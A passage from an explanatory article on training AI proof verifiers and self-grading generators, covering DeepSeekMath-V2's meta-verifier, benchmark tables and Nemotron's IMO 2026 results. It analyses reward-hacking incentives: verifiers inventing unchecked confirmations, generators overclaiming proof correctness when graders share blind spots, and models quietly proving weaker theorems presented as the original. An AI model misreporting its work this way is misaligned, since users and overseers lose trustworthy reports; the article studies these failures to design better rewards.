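Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. On a harder set of proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 54.0%. A stricter prompt reached 57.6% without training. They also tested the model on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Training barely changed the share of accepted solutions that were correct, from 60.4% to 62.6%, but the share of correct solutions that the model accepted fell from 67% to 17%. They suspect that the model learned to notice missing justifications and other matters of style, and became stricter, without getting much better at judging the mathematics.

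### Checking the criticism

Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier* to stop the verifier from inventing faults. This second model checks whether each fault named in the verifier's analysis exists, whether the analysis explains it accurately, and whether the faults justify the verifier's score. The researchers trained it to predict the ratings that experts gave a set of these analyses.

The meta-verifier gives 0 if none of the named faults is real, and 0.5 if only some are. It also gives 0.5 if the faults are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them. Otherwise it gives 1. The verifier's reward then becomes

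*R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta),

where *R*(score) is the earlier term 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| and *R*(meta) is the new rating. The analysis that claims 3³ − 3 is 21 now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, while the one that names the real gap still earns 1.

The meta-verifier doesn't look for faults that the verifier missed. Under its instructions, it must accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. If an expert has scored the proof, an analysis that misses those errors still loses reward, because *R*(score) falls. By contrast, *ScalePRM* uses a critique prompt that instructs the reviewing model to look for missed errors as well.

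The instructions also exclude any favourable statement about the proof in the analysis. When judging a correct proof, the verifier could probably write "I tested the first thousand cases with a program" without having done so and still earn the full reward. Meta-verification therefore discourages invented faults but does little about invented confirmations. A reported fault that doesn't exist isn't necessarily evidence of a fabricated check either, since the verifier may have tried the calculation and got it wrong. Shao and colleagues did not count fabricated checks.

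On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the researchers added *R*(meta), while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. These ratings come from the meta-verifier, the same kind of judge that had rewarded the verifier, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes analyses that name no faults, so it does not mean that 96% of the named faults were real.

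*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a test that relies more on people. Experts with doctoral-level training analysed 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics and marked where the invalid ones failed. Eleven models then judged the proofs. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, also compared every model's reasons with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

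| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave inadequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Across the eleven models, the average share of invalid proofs rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower when rejections counted only if the reasons were adequate.

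Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier with about 2,000 expert annotations. They added one component at a time and tested the verifier on 94 proofs kept out of training. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
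| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, which did not happen in DeepSeek's experiment. But the difference of 4.8 points in rejecting invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs. The model that rated the reasons was given the expert's notes, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge without such notes whether a fault is real. Adding correct proofs to the training data produced the largest improvement, because the expert-annotated proofs were mostly wrong and had trained the verifier to reject proofs too often.

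Restricting the form of reasons can also make them easier to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains verifiers for images, has the model give a fault's location in a structured format, so a fixed rule can compute the reward. The paper also reports more accurate verdicts when the verdict and the location are separate training objectives, whereas Shao and colleagues multiply the corresponding rewards into one.

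### Grading its own proof

The generator, which writes the proofs, starts as a copy of the trained verifier. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they made honest self-assessment part of the generator's reward.

The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of the proof and a score for it, *s*′. The verifier gives the proof its own score, *s*, and also rates the generator's analysis as a meta-verifier would. The generator's reward is

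*R* = *R*(format) × (0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × *R*(score) × *R*(meta)).

Most of the reward is for the proof, and up to 0.24 is for the self-assessment. Suppose the generator writes the five-case proof about *n*³ − *n*, and the verifier correctly scores it 0. If the generator claims that the proof is complete and gives itself 1, *R*(score) is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0, and the reward is

0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × 1 = 0.

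*R*(meta) is 1 in this case because the generator named no false faults. If the generator instead admits that five cases aren't enough and gives itself 0, the reward is

0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24.

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns a reward of 1. If a proof deserves 0.5, the model earns 0.62 for grading it accurately and 0.50 for claiming it is perfect. The model can't get a high reward by deliberately writing bad proofs that are easy to grade, because accurately grading a worthless proof earns at most 0.24.

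The reward does not always favour caution, though. Suppose the generator thinks the verifier will score its proof 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Declaring the proof correct earns an average of 0.24*p* for the self-assessment. Giving it 0 and naming faults earns 0.24(1 − *p*)*m*, where *m* is the average rating of those faults when the proof is bad. Declaring the proof correct pays better when

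*p* > *m* / (1 + *m*).

If *m* is 0.8, this happens whenever *p* is above about 44%. The generator can then earn a higher reward by reporting no faults in a proof that it predicts will fail, because a report that lists no faults can't list a false one.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. At first, experts labelled these with the help of several analyses from the verifier. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling:

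1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes *m* meta-verification assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of these confirm its findings.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the review, the proof is labelled 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

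Repetition helps because one analysis can miss a fault that another finds. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a fault, at least one of 64 will find it about 96% of the time. The review is needed because repetition also makes false reports more likely. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of inventing a fault, at least one of the 64 would report a false fault in about 96% of correct proofs.

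Shao and colleagues argue that this works because confirming a fault is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure.

Human judgement enters the training through the experts' scores for proofs, their ratings of analyses, and the labels from earlier rounds. Later labels depend on what the models learned from those examples. If the verifier has a 0% chance of detecting a kind of fault, rather than a 5% chance, all 64 analyses will miss it, the proof will be labelled correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept that fault.

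### Contest results and the search behind them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, chose 8 analyses of each, and wrote a revised proof for every proof-analysis pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The final generator wrote and checked all the proofs itself, and mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring ones.

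| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, a gold-medal score |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and part of another, a gold-medal score |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, DeepSeek's experts gave DeepseekMath-V2 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced half.

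These results measure the quality of the final proofs and are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't separate the benefit of honest self-grading from that of writing hundreds of proofs per problem. Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that on problems not fully solved, the generator typically identified real faults in its own proofs. The second finding is the paper's most direct evidence of sound self-verification, but it covers only a few problems.

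A larger experiment used 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. For each problem, the generator made 32 attempts and could revise each one up to seven times, stopping when it gave its own proof a perfect score. The average quality of the proofs rose substantially with more revisions. The proofs that the generator rated highest were also significantly better than average.

The final verifier graded the proofs by majority vote over 32 analyses. The generator had started as a copy of a verifier and learned from a verifier's scores, so the experiment shows only that its self-grades agree with the verifier's. Experts would have to grade the proofs to show that both are right. They would also have to check the finding that DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded that comparison.

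### When every grader misses the same fault

If the verifier shares the generator's blind spot, the generator earns more for calling a faulty proof correct than for admitting the fault. If the verifier had accepted the five-case proof and scored it 1, the generator would have earned 1.00 for declaring the proof correct and only 0.76 for honestly scoring it 0.

In a successor paper, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to write and verify proofs. One version learned by imitating proofs, verdicts and meta-verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another learned by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward design, except that the researchers set the weight of the self-assessment to zero. They don't report a comparison with and without it, so their results don't show whether the self-assessment helps.

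Nemotron officially took part in IMO 2026 and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, using about 2.3 billion tokens. Official graders gave four of its proofs full marks and the other two one point each. Nemotron's own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32, and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 later gave about the same total. Both gave too much credit to the same two weak proofs, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot". The overestimate was only about two points, and Nemotron's verifiers had not unanimously accepted either proof.

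The researchers also tested different acceptance rules on 300 proofs, treating the jury's verdicts as correct.

| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 checks by the original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| All 8 checks by the version trained on examples | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 checks by the two trained versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of those 16 checks | 17.0% | 59.4% |
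| At least 12 of those 16 checks | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Requiring all 16 checks to agree kept out nearly every wrong proof but rejected about four in five correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues chose this rule because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for a better one, while a wrongly rejected proof can still be revised or submitted. The figures can't include faults that the jury also missed, and the set contained more difficult, high-scoring proofs than usual.

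One of the 25 accepted proofs was completely wrong. It claimed that a certain value was the best possible, but a counterexample refuted this. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had checked the proof eight times and given it full marks every time, while the jury gave it 0. Models from other companies caught an error that more checks by the same family would probably have missed, although the IMO results show that they can also make the same mistakes.

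A proof can also be correct but prove a different statement from the one asked. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for open mathematical problems, found that models sometimes changed a quantifier, added an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. For example, a model asked to prove that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every integer *n* might prove it only for even *n*. A verifier that checks each step but doesn't compare the theorem with the question would accept this proof. In the paper's experiments, a single verifier with too many things to check often missed critical problems.

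Human graders remain the best available reference, but they disagree too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Their grades were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one point for 85%. Their agreement score was 0.76, where 0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement, and larger differences lower the score more. None of the 20 language models tested scored as high.
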